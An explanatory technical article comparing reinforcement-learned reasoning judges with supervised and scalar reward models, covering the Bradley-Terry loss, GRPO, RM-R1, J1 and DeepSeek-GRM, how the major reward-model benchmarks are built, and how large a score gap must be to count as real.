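# How much reinforcement-learned judges beat supervised and scalar reward models

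## Reward models, reasoning judges and the benchmarks that compare them

A reward model scores or ranks another language model's answers, so that developers can train that model on the scores or pick its best answer. Developers need reward models because most of what people want from a chatbot can't be checked automatically. A program can run tests on code or compare a sum with the answer key, but it can't verify that a letter of condolence is tactful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses a reward model trained to approximate human opinion. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they let the language model, now called the policy, write answers, score those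 answers with the reward model, and adjust the policy towards whatever scored well. No human rates the answers in this last step, so the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes.

Reward models can also be used for best-of-N sampling, which takes less compute because it involves no further training. The developer draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that the reward model ranks first.

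Since 2025, many research groups have built reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, trained them by reinforcement learning, and reported that they beat older reward models.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The basic data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. The label may come from a paid annotator, another language model or, in maths and code, an automatic check. A scalar reward model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number in one pass, without written reasoning. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) describes the usual construction, which replaces the layers of a language model that would produce the next word with a linear layer that has one output.

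Annotators supply choices, though, and the model outputs scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that answer 1 is preferred to answer 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

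Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores a reward model gave to three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same answer with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong, scored 4.47. A third answer, which repeats the mistake and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

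The first two scores differ by 0.01, so the formula gives the correct answer a 50.25% probability of winning and a loss of 0.688, just under the 0.693 of a coin toss. A benchmark would still count this pair as a success, since accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Between the correct answer and the longer wrong one, the difference is −0.18, so the probability falls to 45.5% and the loss rises to 0.787. A training step on this pair would raise the correct answer's score and lower the wrong one's, in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the wrong outcome, here 0.545. For a pair that the model already separates correctly by three points, that probability would be only 0.047.

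The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the result. A score of 4.48 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

### Judges that write their verdict

A generative judge is a language model that gives its verdict as text. The simplest kind is an ordinary chat model, with no extra training, that is prompted with a question and two answers and asked which answer is better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how researchers then began training judges, first with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of good and bad outputs), and more recently with reinforcement learning.

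Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a given text, and for a judge that text can be one of two quite different kinds. One is the verdict alone, where the judge reads a pair of responses and learns to output "A" or "B". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, classes models that learn a label token as "probability-based", since the token's probability can serve as a score. Such a judge is closely related to a scalar model, and neither writes any reasoning.

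The other text is a full written judgment. In this method, called distillation, a stronger model explains why the chosen answer in each pair is better, and the student learns to reproduce the explanation and the verdict. The student learns a way of reasoning, but the training loss covers every word of the teacher's text, including words that don't affect the verdict.

Reinforcement learning does away with the teacher's text. For each pair the judge writes several judgments of its own, and a simple rule compares each verdict with the label. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, give a reward of +1 for a match and −1 for anything else. They then update the judge with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that measures each output against the others for the same prompt. With $G$ judgments and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, judgment $i$ gets the advantage

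$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

and the update makes the words of judgments with a positive advantage more likely and the words of the rest less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Chen and colleagues sample seven judgments per pair. If five are right and two wrong, each right one gets about +0.63 and each wrong one about −1.58. If all seven agree, every reward equals the mean and the pair teaches the judge nothing. The reward depends on the verdict alone, so the update reinforces poor reasoning too, whenever it happens to end in the right letter.

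Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a variant of this loop in *J1*. They give a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, show the judge every pair in both orders, and give a consistency reward only when both verdicts are correct. This counters position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. They also train a pointwise judge, which reads one answer at a time and ends its reasoning with a score from 0 to 10. It earns the reward if it scores the chosen answer in a pair higher than the other. When comparing results, it is easy to overlook that a scalar model scores each answer separately, whereas the main J1 and RM-R1 judges read both answers together.

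### Three claims that one number can mix

When a paper reports that a reinforcement-learned judge beats earlier reward models, readers may interpret this as any of three claims, each of which needs a separate experiment.

- **Reasoning beats no reasoning.** The test is two supervised judges from the same base model and the same pairs, one of which learns bare verdicts and the other written judgments.
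- **Reinforcement learning beats supervised training.** Here both judges should reason and both should see the same pairs, while one imitates a text and the other earns rewards.
- **Generative beats scalar.** This needs a scalar model with the same base and the same pairs as the judge.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, reasoning might help a great deal even if reinforcement learning adds little beyond distillation. Judges trained with reinforcement learning might also beat every kind of supervised judge and still lose to a well-trained scalar model.

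The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, which Chen and colleagues built on Qwen-2.5, averages 81.2 across three benchmarks. The best scalar model in their comparison, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averages 78.8. The two systems differ in base model, size, training pairs, output format, use of reasoning and training method, and the 2.4-point difference could come from any of these.

A second comparison in the same paper separates some of these effects. With about 9,000 training pairs, SFT on bare verdicts scores 76.6 and distillation scores 79.2, so reasoning adds 2.6 points without reinforcement learning. The full recipe adds another 2.0 points, but it includes about 64,000 more training examples as well as reinforcement learning. Neither comparison includes a scalar model built from Qwen, so the third claim remains untested there, although the judge trained on bare verdicts with the full data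 scores 77.4, which is below the best scalar model.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* nevertheless makes the third claim, stating that generative reward models generalise more robustly to unfamiliar data than discriminative ones, which include scalar models. The choice of scalar models for comparison matters here too, and it has been slow to change. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, from November 2026, still compares its judge with scalar models that mostly date from 2024.

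### What the benchmarks contain

Nearly all the numbers in this debate come from six benchmarks. In each, the researchers know or have decided which answer is better, and a model's accuracy is the share of items on which it ranks that answer first.

**RewardBench** came first, in March 2024. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues assembled prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, mostly from existing datasets, and had people verify them. There are 358 chat items, 456 in a harder chat section, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. (An appendix to RM-R1 swaps the last two figures.) Some items are very easy, such as those that pair an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. The harder chat section includes rejected answers that look polished but respond to a slightly different question, and most of the reasoning section pairs working code with a buggy version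 of the same code. Leading models now score above 90%, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

Liu, Yao and colleagues built **RM-Bench** in response to pairs like the GPT-4 Turbo one, where a model can choose correctly by recognising the stronger writer's style. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the wrong one contains a subtle error. For dangerous prompts, an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. Human annotators checked the chat items, while unit tests and answer keys determined which code and maths answers were correct. The benchmark has 129 prompts for chat, 441 for safety, 529 for maths and 228 for code. Each answer appears in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The "hard" score covers the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Liu and colleagues found that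 a leading scalar model of 2024 scored 46.6% on these, which is worse than guessing.

**RMB** (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is broader, but its labels are less certain. It covers 37 helpfulness scenarios and 12 harmlessness scenarios, with prompts from real users and answers from 14 language models. GPT-4 scored every answer on a five-point scale, and these scores determine which answer counts as better. On a sample of pairs, human annotators agreed with the labels 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. The benchmark would therefore mark a reward model that matched those annotators perfectly as wrong on roughly a quarter of the items. GPT-4o topped the original leaderboard, but it may have benefited from labels produced by a related model.

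Besides pairs, RMB has best-of-N lists, each with one winner and at least two losers. A model passes a list only if it ranks the winner above every loser. A model that scored responses at random would pass at most a third of the time, and a pairwise judge that chose at random in each comparison would pass at most a quarter of the time.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from pairs of responses labelled by correctness rather than human preference. They sampled GPT-4o repeatedly on hard questions with known answers and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect response. The main set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. It is small enough that a gap of a few points may be noise. A further 270 pairs come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

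On JudgeBench, a judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that guesses independently each time is right in both orders 25% of the time, while a scalar model with random scores is right 50% of the time, because its scores don't depend on the order. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the prompted Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9%, a generative judge that the company Skywork had fine-tuned from it scored 53.4%, and Skywork's scalar model, built on the same base, scored 62.3%. The scoring rule accounts for an unknown part of the scalar model's lead.

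*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced **PPE** (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which consists of two benchmarks. One of them, PPE Preference, uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 models and more than 121 languages. Accuracy excludes ties, which is presumably why Whitehouse and colleagues list 10,200 samples rather than the full 16,038. People disagree about which answer is better, so no model should be expected to come near 100%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues put the ceiling on some older preference datasets at 60 to 70%.

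PPE Correctness tests whether a judge or reward model can identify the correct answer, regardless of which answer people prefer. Frick and colleagues took five benchmarks with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following, and drew 32 answers per prompt from one of four models. They discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. For each remaining prompt, they sampled five pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

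The newest of the six is **RewardBench 2** (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). About 70% of its prompts are previously unused questions from real users, which reduces the risk that models were trained on the test items. In five sections, the model must pick the one good answer out of four. These sections cover factuality (475 items), precise instruction following (160), maths (183), safety (450) and "focus", or whether an answer stays on the question (495). The labelling method differs by section. For example, two language models must agree on factuality labels, programs check whether an instruction was obeyed, and maths labels come from majority voting with a manual check. A sixth section, Ties, has 102 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets more credit if the gap between right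 and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

| Benchmark | The model chooses between | Size | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | two answers | 2,985 pairs | 50% |
| RM-Bench | two answers, three styles each | 1,327 prompts, 11,943 comparisons | 50% |
| RMB, pairs | two answers | 17,131 pairs | 50% |
| RMB, best-of-N | one winner and two or more losers | 3,786 lists | 33% or less |
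| JudgeBench | two answers | 350 pairs | 50% scalar, 25% pairwise judge |
| PPE Preference | two answers | 16,038 votes, ties included | 50% |
| PPE Correctness | two answers | 2,555 prompts, five pairs each | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | four answers (more in Ties) | 1,865 prompts | 25% outside Ties |

Few models have scores on all of these. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists results for scalar models and generative judges in one table, but many of the cells for reasoning judges are empty. The only benchmarks with scores for both RM-R1 and J1 are RewardBench and RM-Bench. RM-R1 also has a score on RMB, and J1 has scores on JudgeBench and both halves of PPE. Neither has a score on RewardBench 2.

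## How benchmark scores are computed and how small a gap they can detect

Chen and colleagues trained two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1, one from an ordinary Qwen chat model and the other from a Qwen model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The first scores 91.4 on RewardBench and the second 90.9. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, and a different set of the same size and kind might easily have reversed that order.

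### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar questions. The measured accuracy is then an estimate of the accuracy on the whole supply, and the standard error is the typical size of the miss. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

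Each item scores 1 or 0, with variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true score. The average over $n$ independent items has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and its standard error is the square root of that. The measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true score in about 95% of samples.

RewardBench needs one more step, because its headline score is the plain average of four section scores. (The original leaderboard also had a fifth section of older datasets at half weight, which RM-R1 and J1 leave out.) The sections contain different items, so their errors are independent and their variances add up:

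$$SE_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 + SE_3^2 + SE_4^2}.$$

For the version of RM-R1 that scores 91.4, this gives:

| Section | Items | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 95.3 | 1.12 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 83.1 | 1.75 |
| Safety | 740 | 91.9 | 1.00 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 95.2 | 0.57 |
| Average | 2,985 | 91.4 | 0.59 |

Lambert and colleagues list five safety subsets that total 740 items, and 447 maths and 984 code items that total 1,431. RM-R1's appendix swaps these two totals, but using its figures would barely change the result (0.58 instead of 0.59), because more than half of the variance comes from Chat Hard.

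The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores is to add the variances of the scores. Each score has a standard error of about 0.59 points, so the standard error of the difference is 0.84 points, and a gap has to reach about 1.6 points to pass the usual 95% test. The gap between 91.4 and 90.9 is only 0.5 points. More than half the time, two equally good models would differ by at least that much.

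### Comparing two models on the same items

This calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats the two models as if they had sat different exams. In fact they answered the same items, and some items are hard for everyone. A paired test uses this. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out in the difference, so only the disagreements matter. If model A alone is right on a share $b$ of the items and model B alone on a share $c$, the difference in accuracy is $b-c$, with standard error

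$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If two judges were each right on 91% of 2,985 items and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 16% of the items, and the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be 0.74 points. If half of each judge's errors fell on the same items, the judges would disagree on 9%, and the standard error would be 0.55 points.

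In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as one model's own standard error. The formulas give the same value when the two models' results correlate at 0.5. At that correlation, the smallest detectable gap on RewardBench would shrink from 1.6 points to about 1.2. Detecting a gap of 0.5 points would require a correlation above 0.9, which would be high even for two models trained on much the same pairs.

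A paired test requires the result on every item, but the tables in judge papers contain only averages. Lambert and colleagues released item-level scores for the models on their leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues released RM-R1 and their evaluation scripts, so someone with the hardware could run the test. Readers with only the published tables have to use the unpaired error or Wang's rule.

### Items that share a prompt

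Both methods assume that the items are independent, but RM-Bench has nine comparisons per prompt, and these clearly aren't independent. A scalar model produces only six scores per prompt, so one odd score can change three comparisons. A judge that lacks the fact at issue will probably get most of the nine wrong.

In Miller's formula for such clusters, the variance is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$ when every cluster has $m$ items whose results correlate at $\rho$. The version of RM-R1 that scores 91.4 on RewardBench scores 79.1 on RM-Bench, which has 11,943 comparisons in 1,327 clusters of nine. If all the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be 0.37 points. With $\rho = 0.5$ it would be 0.83, and if the nine comparisons in each cluster always had the same result it would be 1.12. The true figure must lie in this range, but the published averages aren't enough to work it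 out.

On a benchmark that poses 250 school maths problems in several languages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. RewardBench's code items have the same structure, with 164 problems posed in six programming languages. Its reasoning section also gives maths and code equal weight, although there are more than twice as many code items. In the worst case, the clustering and weighting together raise the standard error of the reasoning score from 0.57 to 0.98 points, but that of the overall RewardBench score only rises from 0.59 to 0.63. PPE Correctness takes five pairs from each prompt, so a score of 73% there has a standard error of between 0.39 and 0.88 points.

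RM-R1's lead of 2.4 points over the best scalar model is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test items. Even if we assume the worst-case standard error for RM-Bench and a generous one point for RMB, RM-R1's three-benchmark average has a standard error of about 0.54, and a gap of 1.5 points would be detectable in an unpaired comparison. The scalar model's lead on RewardBench alone, where it scores 95.1, is also unlikely to be due to chance.

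### JudgeBench and the two kinds of average

JudgeBench is much less able to detect small gaps, especially when papers compare judges on its subsets. The table shows how much a single pair changes each score, along with the standard error for a judge that is right 60% of the time.

| Subset | Pairs | Effect of one pair (points) | Standard error at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 0.65 | 3.9 |
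| Reasoning | 98 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Coding | 42 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| All | 350 | 0.29 | 2.6 |

Two judges scoring near 60% would have to differ by about 7 points overall for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired test, or by about 5 points under Wang's rule. On the coding subset, the unpaired test would require a gap of 21 points to show that one judge is better.

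The overall score also depends on how it is averaged. A micro average is the share of all 350 pairs that the judge gets right. A macro average is the mean of the four subset scores. It gives each coding pair 3.7 times the weight of a knowledge pair and raises the standard error from 2.6 to 3.0. Zhilin Wang pointed out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025) that the official JudgeBench score is a micro average, while Liu and colleagues use a macro average in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper.

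This changes which model ranks first. In that paper's table, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, prompted as a judge at its high-effort setting, scores 86.2, and the strongest Skywork scalar model scores 83.4. Converting the subset scores back into counts gives 283 correct pairs for o3-mini and 286 for Skywork, or micro averages of 80.9 and 81.7. O3-mini's 2.8-point lead becomes a 0.9-point lead for Skywork. O3-mini got all 42 coding pairs right and did worse on knowledge, so it gains from any rule that gives small subsets extra weight. Neither lead is statistically detectable in an unpaired test.

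RewardBench has the same ambiguity, although its official score is the macro average. If every item counted equally, RM-R1 would score 92.5 instead of 91.4. That 1.1-point difference comes from weighting alone, and it is larger than many of the gaps that papers report as improvements. Liu and colleagues list 92.9 for the same model, which neither average explains.

Malik and colleagues compute a model's RewardBench 2 score by averaging its scores on six sections, which have between 102 and 495 prompts each. The scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 76.5, with a standard error of about 1.1 points if the Ties score is treated as an ordinary accuracy. A third of the variance comes from the 160 prompts on precise instruction following. The smallest detectable gap between two models is therefore about 3 points in an unpaired comparison and 2 in a paired one. The eight leading models in the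 paper's table score between 75.3 and 77.2, so the gaps between them are too small to rank them reliably.

### Variation between training runs

The uncertainty discussed so far comes from which items happen to be in the test, with the model held fixed. Recommending a training method is a broader claim, because anyone who follows the recipe will get a slightly different model. The random seed sets the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights. Developers also choose which checkpoint (a saved copy from some point in training) to publish, and a judge that samples its reasoning may reach a different verdict each time it runs.

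Papers sometimes report the variation between runs as though it also covered the error from the choice of test items. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs of one model with different seeds. It warns against using these to judge whether two models differ, because all three runs used the same test items.

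Sampling adds the most noise to scores on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 runs for each of nine reasoning models on maths benchmarks, one of which has only 30 problems. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. These figures shouldn't be applied to judge benchmarks, which are far larger, but any judge that samples its reasoning has the same source of noise. A scalar model doesn't, because it always gives the same answer the same score.

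Whitehouse and colleagues mostly use greedy decoding, in which the judge always writes the most probable next word instead of sampling. This makes a result repeatable, though not necessarily more precise. In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With one sampled answer per question, the variance per question is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from sampling. Averaging many answers to each question removes the 1/6. With greedy decoding, the model is always right on questions where its chance was above one half and always wrong where it was below. The variance is still 1/4, and averaging repeated answers can't reduce it because they are all the same.

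*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model was retrained with only the training seed changed. The resulting variation was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark. The seed may also matter for reward models, but they are a different case, and there is little direct evidence on them.

Liu and colleagues describe a 0.1-point gain from one way of filtering data as "potentially within the error margin of optimization randomness". Before another experiment, they trained reward models on three similar subsets of their data and found that the final scores differed by at most 0.6 points. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, including any variation caused by differences in the data. By this estimate, the 0.4-point gain they report from basic human labelling could be noise, but the 3.2-point gain from their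 full labelling procedure is too large to be noise.

Malik and colleagues list two pairs of scalar models. Within each pair, the models have the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of epochs. One pair scores 60.0 and 59.1 on RewardBench 2, and the other scores 72.9 and 71.9. If the models in each pair differ only in random seed, which the paper doesn't state, the standard deviation between runs is roughly 0.7 points.

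If the standard deviation across training runs is 0.5 points, two training methods with one run each would need to differ by roughly 1.8 points on RewardBench for the gap to be detectable, after including the paired test-set error. The threshold for comparing two particular models is 1.2 points. The last step in RM-R1's ablation raises the score from 90.8 to 91.4, a third of the 1.8 points needed to compare methods. Chen and colleagues, Whitehouse and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all report single scores in their main results tables, without confidence intervals or the spread over training seeds.

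Choosing the best run biases the score upward, in addition to the noise. If ten equally good checkpoints have scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score will on average be about 0.8 points above their mean. Whitehouse and colleagues selected their models by RewardBench accuracy, so J1's score on that benchmark is probably slightly too high. Malik and colleagues report the best scalar model across hyperparameters and seeds for each combination of base model and data.

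### When a judge must be right in both orders

JudgeBench requires a judge to be right with the two answers shown in both orders, a measure known as position-consistent accuracy. Tan and colleagues also accept one correct verdict and one tie, but count two ties as wrong. Under this rule, a guessing judge scores 25%, compared with 50% for a guessing scalar model, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero.

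Tan and colleagues argue that a judge that contradicts itself is guessing or can't reliably tell the answers apart. That seems right, but a scalar model can distinguish answers just as poorly and still get full credit, as with the two answers about Schrödinger's cat whose scores differed by 0.01.

Whitehouse and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter J1 judges 68.9% of JudgeBench pairs correctly with the responses in one order and 72.6% in the other, but only 60.0% in both. On PPE Correctness, the corresponding figures are 72.9%, 72.3% and 61.2%. Their main tables give 60.0% for JudgeBench but 72.9% for PPE Correctness, because the paper uses a single random order for PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

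Pointwise judges have a milder version of the problem because they can give both answers the same score. The pointwise J1 of the same size ties on 16.6% of JudgeBench pairs and gets no credit for them. When Malik and colleagues have a language model rate answers one at a time, a two-way tie for the best rating counts as half a point. They also try a prompt that shows all four answers together and report the better result for each model, which gives prompted judges a small advantage.

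The fairest figure for comparing a pairwise judge with scalar models is probably its average accuracy over the two orders, which is the accuracy it would have if one asked it twice and settled every contradiction with a coin toss. On JudgeBench, the 70-billion-parameter J1 averages 70.8 over the two orders, slightly above the 70.2 that Liu and colleagues list for the scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. They list J1 at 60.0, which makes the scalar model look much better.

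## DeepSeek-GRM and scalar models built from the same base

A judge's verdicts vary between samples, so a developer can sample many verdicts and pool them. DeepSeek and researchers at Tsinghua University built DeepSeek-GRM (April 2025), a generative reward model, around this idea. The main version has 27 billion parameters and was trained from Google's Gemma-2-27B. The researchers also trained a scalar model and a pairwise model from the same base, which allows the comparison that RM-R1 lacked.

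### Principles, critiques and scores

DeepSeek-GRM reads a prompt and the answers to it, then writes principles, which are criteria for judging answers to that prompt. These might be correctness and efficiency for a coding question, or tact and warmth for a letter of condolence. It then writes a critique of the answers based on these principles and gives each answer a whole-number score, usually from 1 to 10.

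The researchers call this method pointwise because every answer gets its own score. But the judge reads all the answers in one prompt, so it can compare them, which a scalar model can't do and which probably helps. *IRPM* (2026) compares a judge that reads each answer alone with one that reads pairs. Both are based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and use the same number of sampled judgments. Averaged over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the pairwise judge scores 73.5 against 71.6 with four judgments per pair, and 75.1 against 73.7 with sixteen. A strictly pairwise judge can face many comparisons, since ten answers make 45 possible pairs. DeepSeek-GRM avoids this by scoring all the answers at once.

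To vote, the judge samples $k$ judgments, and the scores for each answer are added up:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j},$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is the score of answer $i$ in judgment $j$. The order of the answers changes at random between samples, so that position bias tends to cancel out. Adding up scores also gives finer distinctions. A single judgment can easily give two answers a 7 each, but the totals of 32 judgments will rarely be equal.

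The researchers also trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that reads a judgment and estimates whether its verdict is correct. Only the judgments it rates highest count towards the total. Suppose four judgments score answers A and B at 7–8, 8–6, 7–6 and 5–8. If all four count, B wins by 28 to 27. If the meta reward model keeps only the second and third, A wins by 15 to 12.

### Two stages of training

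The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on filtered judgments, or rejection sampling. A larger DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote three judgments for each training item. The researchers discarded judgments that ranked the wrong answer first, and they dropped items as too easy if all three judgments were right. They also sampled one judgment per item with the correct choice given in the prompt, to get examples for items that the model otherwise failed. Judgments written with this hint sometimes skipped the reasoning and went straight to the correct choice. The stage used about 186,000 judgments, mixed with 1.07 million general instruction-following examples.

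Since a stronger model wrote the judgments, this is a form of distillation. The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 237,000 examples. The reward is +1 if the judge scores the best answer strictly higher than every other answer, and −1 otherwise. For items with only one labeled answer, the score must match the label. Training used a stronger penalty than usual for drifting from the starting model, and no separate reward for correct formatting.

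Removing parts of this recipe gives some idea of what each part contributes. The scores below use greedy decoding and are averaged over RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Both stages | 69.9 |
| Both stages, but no written principles | 67.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the filtered judgments | 68.7 |
| First stage only | 68.8 |
| First stage only, without the filtered judgments | 66.1 |
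| First stage only, without the general instruction data | 63.3 |

The filtered judgments raise the score from 66.1 to 68.8, and reinforcement learning without them raises it from 66.1 to 68.7. So the two methods are almost interchangeable here, and each adds much less once the other is in place. On top of the first stage, reinforcement learning adds 1.1 points on average:

- RewardBench rises from 84.5 to 86.0.
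- RMB rises from 67.0 to 69.0.
- PPE Preference rises from 64.1 to 64.7.
- PPE Correctness rises from 59.6 to 59.8.

A four-benchmark average like this has a standard error of about 0.4 points, under fairly cautious assumptions about clustering. By Wang's rule, a gain of 1.1 points is enough to conclude that the final model is better than the one it started from, but not that another run of the same recipe would show the gain. That would take about 1.6 points if training runs vary by 0.5. The second stage also adds training and data, and the researchers don't report a version given the same amount of extra supervised training instead.

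### The scalar and pairwise opponents

DeepSeek-BTRM-27B is a scalar model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. DeepSeek-PairRM-27B reads two answers together and outputs a preference without writing reasoning. The researchers also trained a conventional judge that writes no principles and CLoud-Gemma-2-27B, a hybrid that writes a critique and then outputs a number through a scalar head.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
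|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM (scalar) | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| CLoud (hybrid) | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-PairRM (pairwise) | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, first stage | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
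| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The models all share the same base but only some of their training data, because the researchers gave each baseline all the data "compatible" with its format. Scalar models can't use general instruction data, which shows how to write good replies but doesn't rank them. DeepSeek-GRM trained on over a million such examples, and its first-stage score falls by 5.5 points without them. That may just mean a generative judge needs to learn to follow instructions before it can judge, but the scalar models still couldn't use this data.

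With a single judgment, DeepSeek-GRM leads the scalar model by 1.3 points, and the whole lead comes from RMB. The scalar model averages 72.2 on the other three scores, compared with 70.2 for DeepSeek-GRM.

On RMB, the scalar model is slightly ahead of DeepSeek-GRM on helpfulness, with 83.0 against 80.5 on pairs and 64.0 against 62.3 on best-of-N lists. It is far behind on harmlessness, with 51.0 against 76.1 on pairs and 33.6 against 57.0 on lists. Its score on harmlessness pairs is about what guessing would give. If it had matched DeepSeek-GRM on harmlessness, its overall average would have been 71.7, above DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9.

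So the result depends on why these scalar models fail at safety. Not all scalar models do. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.1 on RewardBench, and a model that guessed on the safety section couldn't score above 87.5, even with perfect scores on the other sections. I think the problem is probably in the training pairs. Perhaps too few were about safety, or the more compliant answer won in too many of them.

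The pairwise model has the same weakness on RMB, where it scores 83.3 on helpfulness pairs and 55.3 on harmlessness pairs. This weakness isn't apparent from its RewardBench average of 87.1, the best single-judgment score in the table. The paper also lists a score of 52.3 for it on RewardBench's safety section, but the other three sections would then have to average 98.7, which isn't plausible when one of them is Chat Hard. A safety score of 52.3 fits the scalar model's average of 81.7 much better, since its other sections would then average 91.5, so two rows in the paper may be swapped. Either way, a developer who chose between these models by their averages could end up with a reward model that can barely tell a harmful answer from a harmless one.

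### What voting adds and what it costs

The researchers report that voting over 8 samples adds 2.7 points to the four-benchmark average and voting over 32 adds 3.1. These gains start from 67.9, the score of one randomly sampled judgment. But a developer who wanted only one judgment would use greedy decoding, which scores 69.9. Measured from there, the gains are smaller:

| Judgments | Plain voting | Gain over greedy | Filtered voting | Gain over greedy |
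|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70.6 | 0.7 | 72.0 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 1.1 | 72.8 | 2.9 |

Plain voting over 32 samples adds as much as reinforcement learning, and filtered voting adds more than twice as much. On RewardBench alone, plain voting adds 2.5 points and filtered voting 4.4, compared with 1.5 from reinforcement learning.

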